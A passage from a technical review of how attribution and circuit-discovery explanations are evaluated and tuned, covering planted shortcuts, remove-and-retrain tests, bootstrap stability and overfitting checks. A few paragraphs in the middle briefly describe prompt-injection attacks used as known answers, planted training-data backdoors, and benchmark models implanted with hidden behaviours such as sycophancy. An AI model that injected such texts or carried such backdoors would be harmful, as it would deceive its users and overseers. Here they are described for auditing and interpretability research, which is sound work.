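The replacement value matters so much because it determines what removal does to the input. Wickstrøm and colleagues give the example of black pixels, which hide what was there in an ordinary photograph. But if an image's background is already black, replacing background pixels with black changes nothing, so the test can't detect whether the model relied on the empty space around a digit. Similarly, a mask marker that one language model was trained with may be meaningless to another.

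The replacement can also favour one explanation method over another. The method that Novello and colleagues introduced hides cells with black, and their deletion and insertion scores use black too. The method therefore measures how the model reacts to the same kind of damage used in the scoring, an advantage that gradient methods such as saliency don't have. The comparison may still be valid, but repeating it with blurred or noisy replacements would show how much of the method's lead depends on using black for both.

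Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under many settings of the test instead of one. In the digit example, the simple average of the ranks is 1.5 for saliency, 2 for LRP and 2.5 for Kernel SHAP. Using many settings makes it harder to gain from a single favourable one. The average rank still depends on which settings someone includes, and if most of them share a bias, the average will have it too.

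### What publishing every configuration would repair

Most of these weaknesses are visible because the papers report more than the winning result. The three LIME rows in AutoXAI are enough to calculate that a slightly lower weight on brevity changes the result. Readers can use the eleven rows in o-MEGA to calculate how much weight faithfulness would need before Gradient SHAP won. If Kriš and colleagues had published only "occlusion, 0.819", readers could not have calculated the narrow range of faithfulness or the influence of plausibility.

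A complete list would give readers the number of configurations and the spread of their scores, which they need to estimate how much luck inflated the best score and to shrink it towards the average. For o-MEGA, the 35 scores from each exhaustive search would show whether the two runs scored the same configurations differently or tried different ones. For the gamma search, the individual scores behind the averaged curves would show whether the best combination stands out or hundreds of others score almost as well.

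Scores for each example would be even more useful. Readers could use them to calculate the standard error, which most of these papers leave out for their tuning results, and to recompute the ranking for one type of text.

The list of attempts has to include the versions of the score that the researchers tried. Someone who tests 35 configurations under four versions of a faithfulness test and reports the most favourable version has made 140 attempts, so a correction for 35 would be too small. Choosing the version before the search begins avoids the problem and takes no extra work.

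Full reporting doesn't replace held-out data, because readers can only estimate from the reported scores how much of the best setting's score is due to luck, while fresh examples measure it. Full reporting also can't settle a disagreement between scores. Novello and colleagues published both sides of their trade-off, but their results don't establish whether six or ten cells more accurately show what MobileNetV2 uses.

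## Checks against known answers and by retraining

When two scores disagree about which settings are better, a user needs evidence that neither score has used. Experimenters can plant a reason for the model's predictions in the training data, so that they know what a correct explanation must show. They can also remove the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important, or keep only those parts, then retrain the model so that it adapts to the gaps and measure its accuracy.

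### Planting a reason for the explanation to find

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, worked out a protocol for input attribution in text classifiers. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data and used them to plant three kinds of rule:

- Single token: #0 or #1 gives the label.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 gives the label, but only if a third invented token is also in the text.
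- Ordered pair: both #0 and #1 occur, and the one that comes first gives the label.

The protocol then goes as follows:

1. Draw random texts from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random places and set the label as the rule requires. These texts made each dataset 20% larger.
2. For the two-token rules, also insert one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that one token proves nothing.
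3. Train one model on the mixed data and a control model on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the planted rule.
5. Explain the first model's predictions, and count how many of the planted tokens are at the top of the ranking.

The fourth step justifies treating the planted tokens as the correct answer. Models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while the control models did no better than chance (50%), so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label.

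Bastings and colleagues used short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text token by token. The table shows the share of planted tokens found, averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and rule:

| Explanation | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.42 | 0.35 |
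| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT ranks second to last for the LSTM. The first two rows differ only in how they reduce a token's gradient to a single attribution, a detail that papers often leave out. The gradient has one component for each number in the token's embedding. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared components, so their signs don't matter, whereas opposite signs cancel in the mean. With components of 3 and −3, the norm is 4.2 and the mean is 0.

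Raising the number of steps in integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 changed almost nothing in most configurations, but explaining BERT's probability instead of its raw output lowered the method's average with the mask baseline from 0.65 to 0.43. For LIME on BERT, going from 100 to 1,000 samples raised the average from 0.68 to 0.82, and 3,000 samples added only 0.01. Replacing words with the unknown-word marker worked better than using the mask marker (0.83 against 0.78). Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because the unknown-word marker appeared during BERT's fine-tuning and the mask marker did not.

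Each figure comes from a single run with one trained model per combination, so a difference of a few hundredths means little. The gap between 0.98 and 0.42 is far too large to come from variation between models or runs.

### Larger models and weaker rules

Real shortcuts rarely decide every case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a milder one in the text-generating model GPT-2. They linked one actor's name to positive film reviews and another's to negative ones, in about 0.3% of 24,862 training reviews. Inserting the misleading name cut accuracy from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative ones. The model therefore relied heavily on the names but still used the rest of the review, so an explanation that ranks an adjective above the actor's name isn't necessarily wrong. Eshuijs and colleagues instead checked whether a planted name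 got a larger attribution than a random name in the same place.

LIME and a new method, head-based token attribution, separated the names better than integrated gradients. The new method traces attention heads' contributions back to the tokens and needs one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. But Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these planted names, so the test is a less independent check of their method than of LIME.

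*TracLLM* (2025) puts the known answer into the prompt instead of the training data. It adds malicious texts to long prompts so that models such as Llama 3.1 8B give an attacker's chosen answer. A correct explanation has to point to those texts. A gradient method did worse than the paper's own method, possibly because gradients become noisy in long prompts. The near-perfect result of gradients on BERT is therefore weak support for using them on a large model with a long prompt.

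Planted answers can also test training-data attribution, which traces an output to training examples. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) presents a faster way to record gradients during training, which matched the quality of an established tool on a small transformer. Nautival also planted backdoors, which are training examples that teach the model a hidden response to a trigger. Gradient attribution found them no better than two simple baselines did, one of which ranks examples by the size of their gradient.

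Such tests are fair only if the planted behaviour is present. *AuditBench* (2026) offers 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as sycophantic deference, that it does not disclose. The benchmark scores tools that an AI agent uses to investigate the models, not attributions. The agent found behaviours more easily when the developers had implanted them by training on synthetic documents than by training on demonstrations.

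*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models with criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than a control model, Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the model doesn't show the behaviour clearly enough, rather than a flaw in the tool.

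### Models with a known mechanism

To check explanations of a model's internal parts, researchers need a model whose circuit is already known. They can make one by writing a small program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and compiling it into a transformer's weights with a tool called Tracr. Every component's role is then known, but the weights are very different from those of an ordinary model. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore trains a new transformer to carry out the same computation with the same circuit. The training penalises any contribution from components outside the circuit, while the weights become more like those of naturally trained models (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026).

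InterpBench uses these models to compare five techniques for finding circuits. Producing more of them is difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 further programs and kept only the 8 models that passed a check. It also notes that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. A circuit method tuned on these models has therefore been shown to work only on small, simple programs.

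Knowing the rule that generated the data is weaker evidence than knowing the model's mechanism. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the model's prediction. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) shows that these can differ in tabular data. Katakam generated data with 20 columns, of which only five or six affected the label, and measured how much of each attribution fell on the irrelevant columns. On data with interacting columns, Katakam's own method put 40% of the attribution on irrelevant columns, and SHAP put 50%.

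Some of the attribution to the irrelevant columns may be correct, so a lower figure is not necessarily better. The networks must have memorised individual examples, probably with the help of those columns, because they had reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random errors. Katakam's method filters out weak directions in the gradients, and it could score well partly by hiding what the networks had memorised. The control model of Bastings and colleagues guards against this problem, because it shows that the texts contain no other useful clue.

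### Removing parts and retraining

Without planted answers, experimenters can still deal with the unnatural inputs that removal creates. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", for image classifiers:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every pixel of every training and test image.
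2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts as better, because the explanation has then removed more of the useful information.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original model was right 76.7% of the time. With a random 90% of pixels removed, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained model reached 63.5%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the model, not from lost information.

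Hooker and colleagues also used artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16. They ranked the features in exactly the wrong order, then removed them in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

On real images, though, ROAR put respected methods below random rankings. SmoothGrad-squared, which squares the gradients from noisy copies of an image and averages them, did far better. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, in which higher accuracy is better. These are the ImageNet accuracies with 90% of the pixels removed:

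| Explanation | Top-ranked pixels removed (lower is better) | Top-ranked pixels kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |

Integrated gradients does worse than random at choosing what to remove but better than random at choosing what to keep. SmoothGrad-squared easily scores best on the removal test but is no better than random at choosing what to keep.

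The shape of the removed area explains part of this. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, retrained a classifier on bird photographs with 90% of each picture missing. Accuracy was 62% when they removed random pixels and 5% when they removed a random rectangle, although neither choice uses information about the model. Blurring a finished attribution map cannot add such information either, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of their 81 comparisons. Someone who tuned a smoothing setting on ROAR would probably choose strong smoothing whether or not it made the explanations more faithful.

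### Negative attributions and the repair

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) traces the poor results of respected methods to negative attributions, which are given to parts of an image that count as evidence against the predicted class. ROAR removes the parts with the highest values first, so those with negative values stay in the image, and they can be very informative.

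Suppose a dataset has 50 pictures each of classes A and B, and the shape of the object always reveals the class. Stripes appear in 30 of the A pictures and 40 of the B pictures, so they are weak evidence for B. A model that used only the stripes, answering B when they are present and A otherwise, would get just 60 pictures right. A model that uses both clues but relies mainly on shape classifies every picture correctly. A correct explanation of this model gives the stripes a positive attribution in B pictures and a negative one in A pictures, where they count against the predicted class. ROAR therefore removes the shape from all the pictures but the stripes only from B pictures. Every picture that still has stripes now belongs to A, so a retrained model can get 80 right from the stripes alone, and removal has made them a stronger clue even though the explanation was correct.

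A part of the input that supports the predicted class can get a negative attribution. If a patch raises the raw output for "kite" by 1 and the outputs for all other classes by 3, the probability of "kite" falls.

Cai and colleagues repair the test by keeping the highest-ranked parts and removing the lowest. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), the extended version of their paper, gives the accuracies with 90% of the pixels removed. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from noisy copies without squaring them:

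| Explanation | Digits, top removed | Digits, top kept | Objects, top removed | Objects, top kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% | 78.6% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Gradient | 88.9% | 94.4% | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3% | 97.3% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 97.0% | 99.0% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

On handwritten digits, integrated gradients moves from last place to first. The extended version also suggests comparing the two tests. For a good explanation, keeping the top-ranked pixels should leave higher accuracy than removing them. On the pictures of objects, integrated gradients passes this comparison, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad fail it.

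To save time, Cai and colleagues replace retraining with fine-tuning, which briefly adjusts the explained model. In the version that needs the least compute, they adjust only the final layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the training time. This is about a hundred times faster, changes the model least, and separates the methods more clearly. On digits, random rankings fell to 32.9%, while integrated gradients stayed at 96.5%.

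Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to rank first on theoretical grounds, and they treat the fact that it did as evidence that the repaired test works. The same result therefore can't also serve as independent proof that integrated gradients is the best method. The test also replaces removed pixels with the value that integrated gradients uses as its baseline, which may give the method an advantage. Still, the test's results can contradict the theory, since integrated gradients was barely better than random on Swin, an image transformer.

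Negative attributions also don't fully explain the earlier results. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, which removes the signs, the basic methods improved only from slightly worse than random to slightly better than random.

Cai and colleagues ran all of these experiments on image classifiers, so their results don't show how well the repair works on text. The problem with signs should arise there too, since a word can be evidence against the predicted label. But a tenth of a film review may contain no opinion, while a tenth of an image can still show the object because neighbouring pixels often repeat each other.

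### Simple rules and changed models

A planted token is easier to learn and to point to than irony or a negation several words away from what it negates. Even among planted rules, success on a simple rule does not reliably predict success on a harder one. Gradient times input found every planted token for the single-token rule in the LSTM, but only 35% of the tokens for the token-in-context rule in long film reviews. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether a tool that succeeds on behaviours implanted in language models by narrow fine-tuning will also succeed on behaviours that arise naturally.

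Both checks also examine a different model from the one the user wants to explain. A planted test needs a copy trained on altered data. Retraining departs further from the original model, because the new one can learn to use information that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a sharp fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed parts mattered to the original. If accuracy stays high, the explanation may be wrong, or the image may contain the same information twice.

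Planted answers are also no longer an independent check once someone tunes on them. Katakam recommends using known answers to select and tune explanation methods automatically, but results from Bastings and colleagues show the risk. For BERT on short film reviews, integrated gradients finds 79% of the planted tokens under the single-token rule with a padding baseline and 71% with a mask-marker baseline. A user who tuned the baseline on that rule would choose padding, but on the ordered-pair rule padding finds only 14%, while the mask marker still finds 71%.

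### Keeping one kind of evidence out of the tuning

The planted test is therefore more useful as a veto than as a tuning score. A user can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the tuning score, its settings, a default configuration and at least two planted rules before the search begins.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on data that contains the planted rules and another copy without them. Continue only if the first copy follows the rules almost always and the second is at chance.
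3. Tune the explanation method on the original model with the chosen score and ordinary validation data.
4. Run the default and the winning configuration once on the same planted examples, and compare them example by example.
5. Reject the winner if it gains on the tuning score but finds clearly fewer planted tokens than the default.

For example, suppose the tuning score replaces words with the mask marker, and the search selects a version of LIME that also uses the mask marker over the default, which uses the unknown-word marker. The gain may be metric bias, since the method and the score damage the text in the same way. On 500 examples with one planted token each, the selected version misses 50 tokens that the default found and finds 20 that the default missed. Its share of tokens found is therefore lower by 30/500 = 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.017. The loss is very unlikely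 to be chance, so the user should return to the default.

If the winning configuration beats the default on the tuning score but finds the same number of planted tokens, as happened with Zhou and Shah's searched rankings, the user has no independent evidence of an improvement and loses little by keeping the default. Testing the second-best configuration, then the third, until one passes would turn the planted examples into validation data, so each new attempt needs a new planted rule.

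## Resampling studies: detecting a fit to one subset of the data

Planted answers help to detect metric bias. Luck in the choice of examples is easier to detect, because this requires only more examples or resamples of the old ones. If a configuration's lead over the others disappears on new examples of the same kind, the configuration fits only its tuning examples.

Some explanations can themselves fit one subset of the data. Researchers compute a single circuit from many prompts, for example, and different prompts can produce a different circuit even with the same settings. LIME explains one text at a time, so the other validation texts affect only the choice of settings.

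### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a paper first posted in 2025, measured how much circuits change from one sample of prompts to another. They used edge attribution patching (EAP), which works on pairs of prompts that call for different answers, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table":

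1. For every edge, take the difference between its values for the two prompts and multiply it by the gradient of the output. This estimates how far the output would move if the edge carried the other prompt's value.
2. Average these scores over all the pairs.
3. Keep the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, much as integrated gradients does.

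To resample the data, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. A bootstrap sample draws as many examples as the original dataset has, with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. They drew 100 such samples and reran the whole procedure on each. They then compared the circuits in pairs with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

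$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no common edge. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 12 have an index of 12/28 = 0.43, even though each shares 60% of its edges with the other.

The three tasks were to name the person who receives an object, to complete a span of years with a later year, and to make a verb agree with its subject. These are the average overlaps between bootstrap samples:

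| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The overall average is 0.56, which means that circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The 1.00 is less impressive than it looks because GPT-2's circuit for verb agreement had only one edge. Without that score, the average is 0.50.

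This can happen because the edge scores are noisy. When Méloux and colleagues measured every edge's effect in GPT-2 exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, which approximates these effects using gradients, it often exceeded the mean. If an edge's mean and standard deviation are both 1, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.1, so an edge like this can enter or leave the circuit by chance if its score is within about 0.1 of the cut-off.

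The bootstrap results are hard to reconcile with another part of the study, where new datasets from the same generator gave an average overlap of 0.79 and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Averages computed from two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as averages computed from two new datasets of the same size. On the indirect-object task, the bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The experiments probably differed in something besides the resampling, such as dataset size. The bootstrap figure of 0.56 is therefore good evidence that circuits can be unstable, but it doesn't reliably indicate how unstable a new circuit will be.

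Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They describe this threshold as tentative.

### Options that leave almost disjoint circuits

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the options of the method. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the later-year task, they ran seven configurations and compared each circuit with the most central of the seven. These three all use EAP-IG:

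| Combining scores across prompts | Replacement value | Edges | Overlap with central circuit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Average over prompts | 28 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Sum | Value for the other prompt | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| Median | Value for the other prompt | 10 | 0.086 | 0.20 |

The circuits of 10 and 28 edges have an overlap of 0.086, which means they share three edges. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if the larger circuit contained all ten edges of the smaller one, the overlap would be only 0.36. The overlap of 0.571 equals 16/28, so the first circuit contains all 16 edges of the second. The second and third circuits therefore share at most three edges, for an overlap of at most 0.13. So switching from the sum to the median was enough to produce an almost disjoint circuit.

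That is not necessarily overfitting, because an edge that matters a great deal for only some prompts can have a high sum but a low median. If an edge scores 5 on 40 prompts and 0 on the other 60, its scores sum to 200, an average of 2 per prompt, but their median is 0. Ranking by the median favours edges that matter for most prompts.

The error column is more worrying for anyone who tunes on it. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's, and its standard deviation across bootstrap samples was about 0.024 for this model and task. A search for the lowest error would choose the first circuit over the one with the next-lowest error because of a difference of 0.01, which chance could easily produce, even though the two circuits give very different explanations.

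### Prompt templates and a more stable estimator

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reply in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that part of the variance comes from the estimator and part from mixing prompts with different sentence patterns, or templates.

Their estimator, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), corrects a flaw in how EAP-IG weights the gradients. Suppose that the input moves from one prompt to the other in $K$ steps, that an edge has the value $a_k$ after step $k$, and that the output has the gradient $g_k$ with respect to it. For an edge that carries a single number, the two scores are

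$$\text{EAP-IG}=(a_K-a_0)\,\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k,\qquad \text{CEAP}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, even if the edge changes much more in some steps than in others. In an example from the paper, an edge changes by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the gradient is 1, then 0, then 1. The edge moves the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, which is its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. If a second edge moves the output by 1, EAP-IG ranks the two in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks such edges correctly when their effects add up. Effects in a real network do not simply add up, so the proof is a reason to prefer CEAP but does not guarantee that its rankings are correct there.

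They tested both estimators on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, using the same three tasks. They drew four subsamples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, found a circuit in each and compared the six possible pairs of circuits, separately for each template. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, so the better estimator removed some of the noise. However, its circuits were not consistently more faithful to the model's behaviour.

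To study templates, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For GPT-2 small on verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. For one pair of prompts, the circuits had 712 and 754 edges but shared only 164, an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. With the first prompt's circuit in place, the wrong form's probability was 0.22 higher.

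An average over mixed templates may therefore not describe any of them well, and it changes with the proportion of each template. When 100 prompts are split evenly between two templates, a bootstrap sample contains between 40 and 60 prompts from the first template about 96% of the time. Edges that are used for only one template move up or down the ranking as that template's share changes.

Templates can't explain all the instability, though. Both papers take the later-year task from the same earlier work, and Wu and colleagues list only one template for it, yet the two Llama models had overlaps of 0.42 and 0.33 on that task. Wu and colleagues did not test Llama, so it is unknown whether CEAP would have raised these overlaps.

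They also tried sparse models, whose training forces most weights to zero, hoping these would use one circuit for every template. On a Python task about closing quotation marks, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 for a sparse model and 0.37 for a comparable ordinary model. On a second Python task, it was 0.39 for both. Each circuit contained about 5% of the edges, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by only about 0.03. In these models, circuits for different templates therefore overlap much more than chance would predict, but they are far from identical.

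They also found that a normalised score can become very large when its divisor is close to zero, which matters for anyone who tunes on such a score. They measure a circuit's unfaithfulness as its deviation from the full model's behaviour, divided by the size of that behaviour. The divisor is close to zero when the model has almost no preference between the answers. For one prompt the score reached 20, while most prompts with the same template scored low. A single value of 20 adds 0.4 to an average over 50 examples. About 36% of bootstrap samples would leave that prompt out, so which setting appears best could depend on whether it was drawn.

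### A benchmark that keeps its test data secret

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark divides its data into four parts to guard against this kind of luck. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, describes the purpose of each part. Researchers find circuits on the training data, choose settings on the validation data, and use a public test set for quick checks. They then upload their circuits to a leaderboard, which scores them on a secret test set.

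| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Secret test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Science questions, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Researchers are less likely to end up tuning on the secret set than on the public one. For the indirect-object task, the secret set also contains names and objects that are in neither the public training data nor the public test data, so a circuit that depended on particular names would do worse on it. The multiple-choice task has only 50 secret questions, so small differences on it mean little.

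One competing team used the bootstrap to try to improve circuits. The team dropped edges whose score changed sign between resamples, and made two other changes to how it selected edges. Arad and colleagues report how far each circuit's faithfulness was from the full model's, where 0 is best and random circuits score about 0.7. In eight of nine comparisons, the team's result was within 0.01 of plain EAP-IG. In the ninth, Llama on multiple choice, it was much worse (0.45 against 0.14). Filtering out unstable edges is a sensible precaution, but these results don't show that it makes circuits more faithful on new data, and its effect can't be separated from that of the other two changes.

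### Explainers that learn their weights from data

A tuned version of LIME has perhaps four settings, while some newer explanation methods learn hundreds of parameters from examples and so can fit chance patterns far more easily.

AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, attributes a language model's answer to parts of its prompt. It learns one weight $\theta_h$ for each attention head and gives part $i$ of the prompt the attribution

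$$s_i=\sum_h \theta_h A_{h,i},$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to that part while the model writes the answer. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so there are 1,024 weights to learn. For training, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, removed a random half of the prompt's tokens 32 times for each, and adjusted the weights until the attributions predicted the changes in the answer's probability. That takes about 64,000 runs of the language model, but explaining a new answer afterwards costs less than one.

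To check whether AT2 overfits, the researchers trained one version on the task of interest and another on Dolly, a general collection of instructions. They tested both on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, with Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini. The general version did about as well as the task-specific one. Both beat gradients and a plain average of the attention weights, and did nearly as well as a separate formula fitted to each answer using many removals. The learned weights also worked for whole sentences, although training had used only single tokens. AT2 probably overfits so little because its formula is simple and it is trained on many measurements per weight.

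The tests measure success by removing parts of the prompt, as the training did, so they can't rule out metric bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got more independent evidence from questions that need two passages among many distractors. When they kept only the passages with the highest attributions, the models' answers improved. They used weights trained on the same dataset, so the result doesn't add to the evidence on transfer between datasets.

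ExpNet has a different goal. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained it to predict which words people mark as the reason for a label, so its scores measure plausibility. For each token it receives 24 attention values from BERT's last layer. Twelve show how strongly BERT's summary token attends to that token, and twelve show the reverse. A small network with 417 adjustable numbers turns them into one attribution. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third, with a separately fine-tuned BERT for each task. The table shows agreement with human markings, where 1 is perfect:

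| Explanation | Film reviews | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Best of twelve other methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| ExpNet, attention from the summary token only | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.484 |
| ExpNet, attention to the summary token only | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |
| Same network, BERT's internal states as input | 0.352 | 0.198 | 0.334 |

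ExpNet comes first on all three unseen tasks, which is good evidence that it did not merely memorise its training data. On the grammar task, however, random markings beat all twelve other methods, so the paper's stated gain of 31% over the best of them overstates the achievement. ExpNet's gain over random markings is 21%, and its 95% interval, 0.389 to 0.547, only just excludes the random score. The comparison also required the other methods to mark 15 tokens per sentence. Many sentences in this dataset are shorter, so the methods probably marked every token in them. On a ranking measure that needs no cut-off, ExpNet led only on film reviews.

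The lower rows show how tuning on one dataset can mislead. Someone who compared the versions on hate speech alone would choose attention to the summary token, which scores 0.503 there but barely beats random markings on film reviews. The network that uses BERT's internal states receives 768 numbers per token instead of 24 and does worse on every unseen task. With so many inputs, it may have learned patterns specific to the two training tasks.

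### Tests for a tuned configuration

Most of the following tests don't require generating new explanations if the user has saved every configuration's score on every example.

A natural start is to compare the winner's validation score with its test score, but the gap between them is noisy. With the theory section's spread of 0.25 between examples, 50 validation examples and 200 test examples, the gap has a standard error of 0.25 × √(1/50 + 1/200) = 0.04. The winner's lead over the default configuration is more informative because their shared noise cancels out. If the two configurations' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the lead on 200 test examples has a standard error of only 0.011. If a lead of 0.05 in validation shrinks to 0.01 in the test, tuning has gained little or nothing.

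When examples are too scarce for a separate test set, nested cross-validation uses each of them for both purposes, but never at the same time:

1. Divide the examples into five parts.
2. Set one part aside and find the configuration with the best average on the other four.
3. Record how that configuration scores on the part set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other parts, and average the five recorded scores.

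The result estimates how well the tuning procedure works on new examples, and the user can compare it with the average for the default settings. For an explainer that learns weights, step 2 contains its own cross-validation, the inner loop that gives the method its name. The user trains each version on three of the four parts, scores it on the fourth, and rotates the parts. Occlusion and LIME learn nothing from the other examples, so a plain average is enough for them.

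The bootstrap shows how firmly the data favour the winner:

1. Draw as many examples as the validation set has, with replacement, and keep all the configurations' scores for an example together.
2. Average the scores and note which configuration wins.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count the wins.

A low count is harmless if two practically identical configurations split the wins, like the two kernel widths that o-MEGA searches with cosine distance. The user should therefore also record how much each configuration loses by.

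A learning curve shows whether more validation data would help. The user draws random validation sets of 25, 50, 100 and 200 examples, picks the best-scoring setting on each, and scores all the chosen settings on the same test set. Repeating the draw about 100 times for each size gives a smooth curve. If test scores are still rising at 200 examples, more validation data should improve the choice of setting. If the curve is flat and no higher than the default setting's score, tuning gives no improvement on this measure.

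All of these tests can give false comfort if similar examples end up on both sides of a random split. Results like those of Wu and colleagues are a reason to split by template, topic or source, so that every example from one group falls on the same side. The bootstrap should then draw whole groups. This matters because related examples carry less information than their number suggests. If a validation set contains groups of $m$ examples and the scores within a group have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ examples are worth only

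$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

Fifty prompts from five templates provide about as much information as 14 independent prompts if scores within a template have a correlation of 0.3. A configuration that scores best on a random split but not on a split by template is probably overfitted to the templates.

Finally, the user should run the same search on random attributions. If the search compares 20 configurations of LIME, the control is 20 sets of random attributions, each from a different seed. The user scores them on the validation data, keeps the best seed and scores its attributions on the test data. The best seed's lead over the average seed on the validation data shows how much selection alone can add, and its test score is a baseline for attributions that carry no information. For a learned explainer, a stronger control is to shuffle the human markings within each training text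 and retrain. If the explainer still scores well, it has learned something other than the reasons people marked.

### An example with 50 reviews

Suppose a user tunes the window size of occlusion on 50 film reviews, and the default is one word. The scores below are invented and again have a spread of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.8. The last column gives the expected number of wins if the bootstrap averages are approximately normal.

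| Window | Average comprehensiveness | Wins in 1,000 resamples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 0.292 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.312 | 193 |
| 3 | 0.320 | 379 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 274 |
| 5 | 0.308 | 132 |

A window of three has the best score, but a different window scores best in 62% of the resamples. Its score is 0.010 above the average of all five windows. If all five were equally good, the best would still lead the average by about 0.018 by chance, according to the expected-maximum calculation. These 50 reviews are therefore not good evidence that the windows differ.

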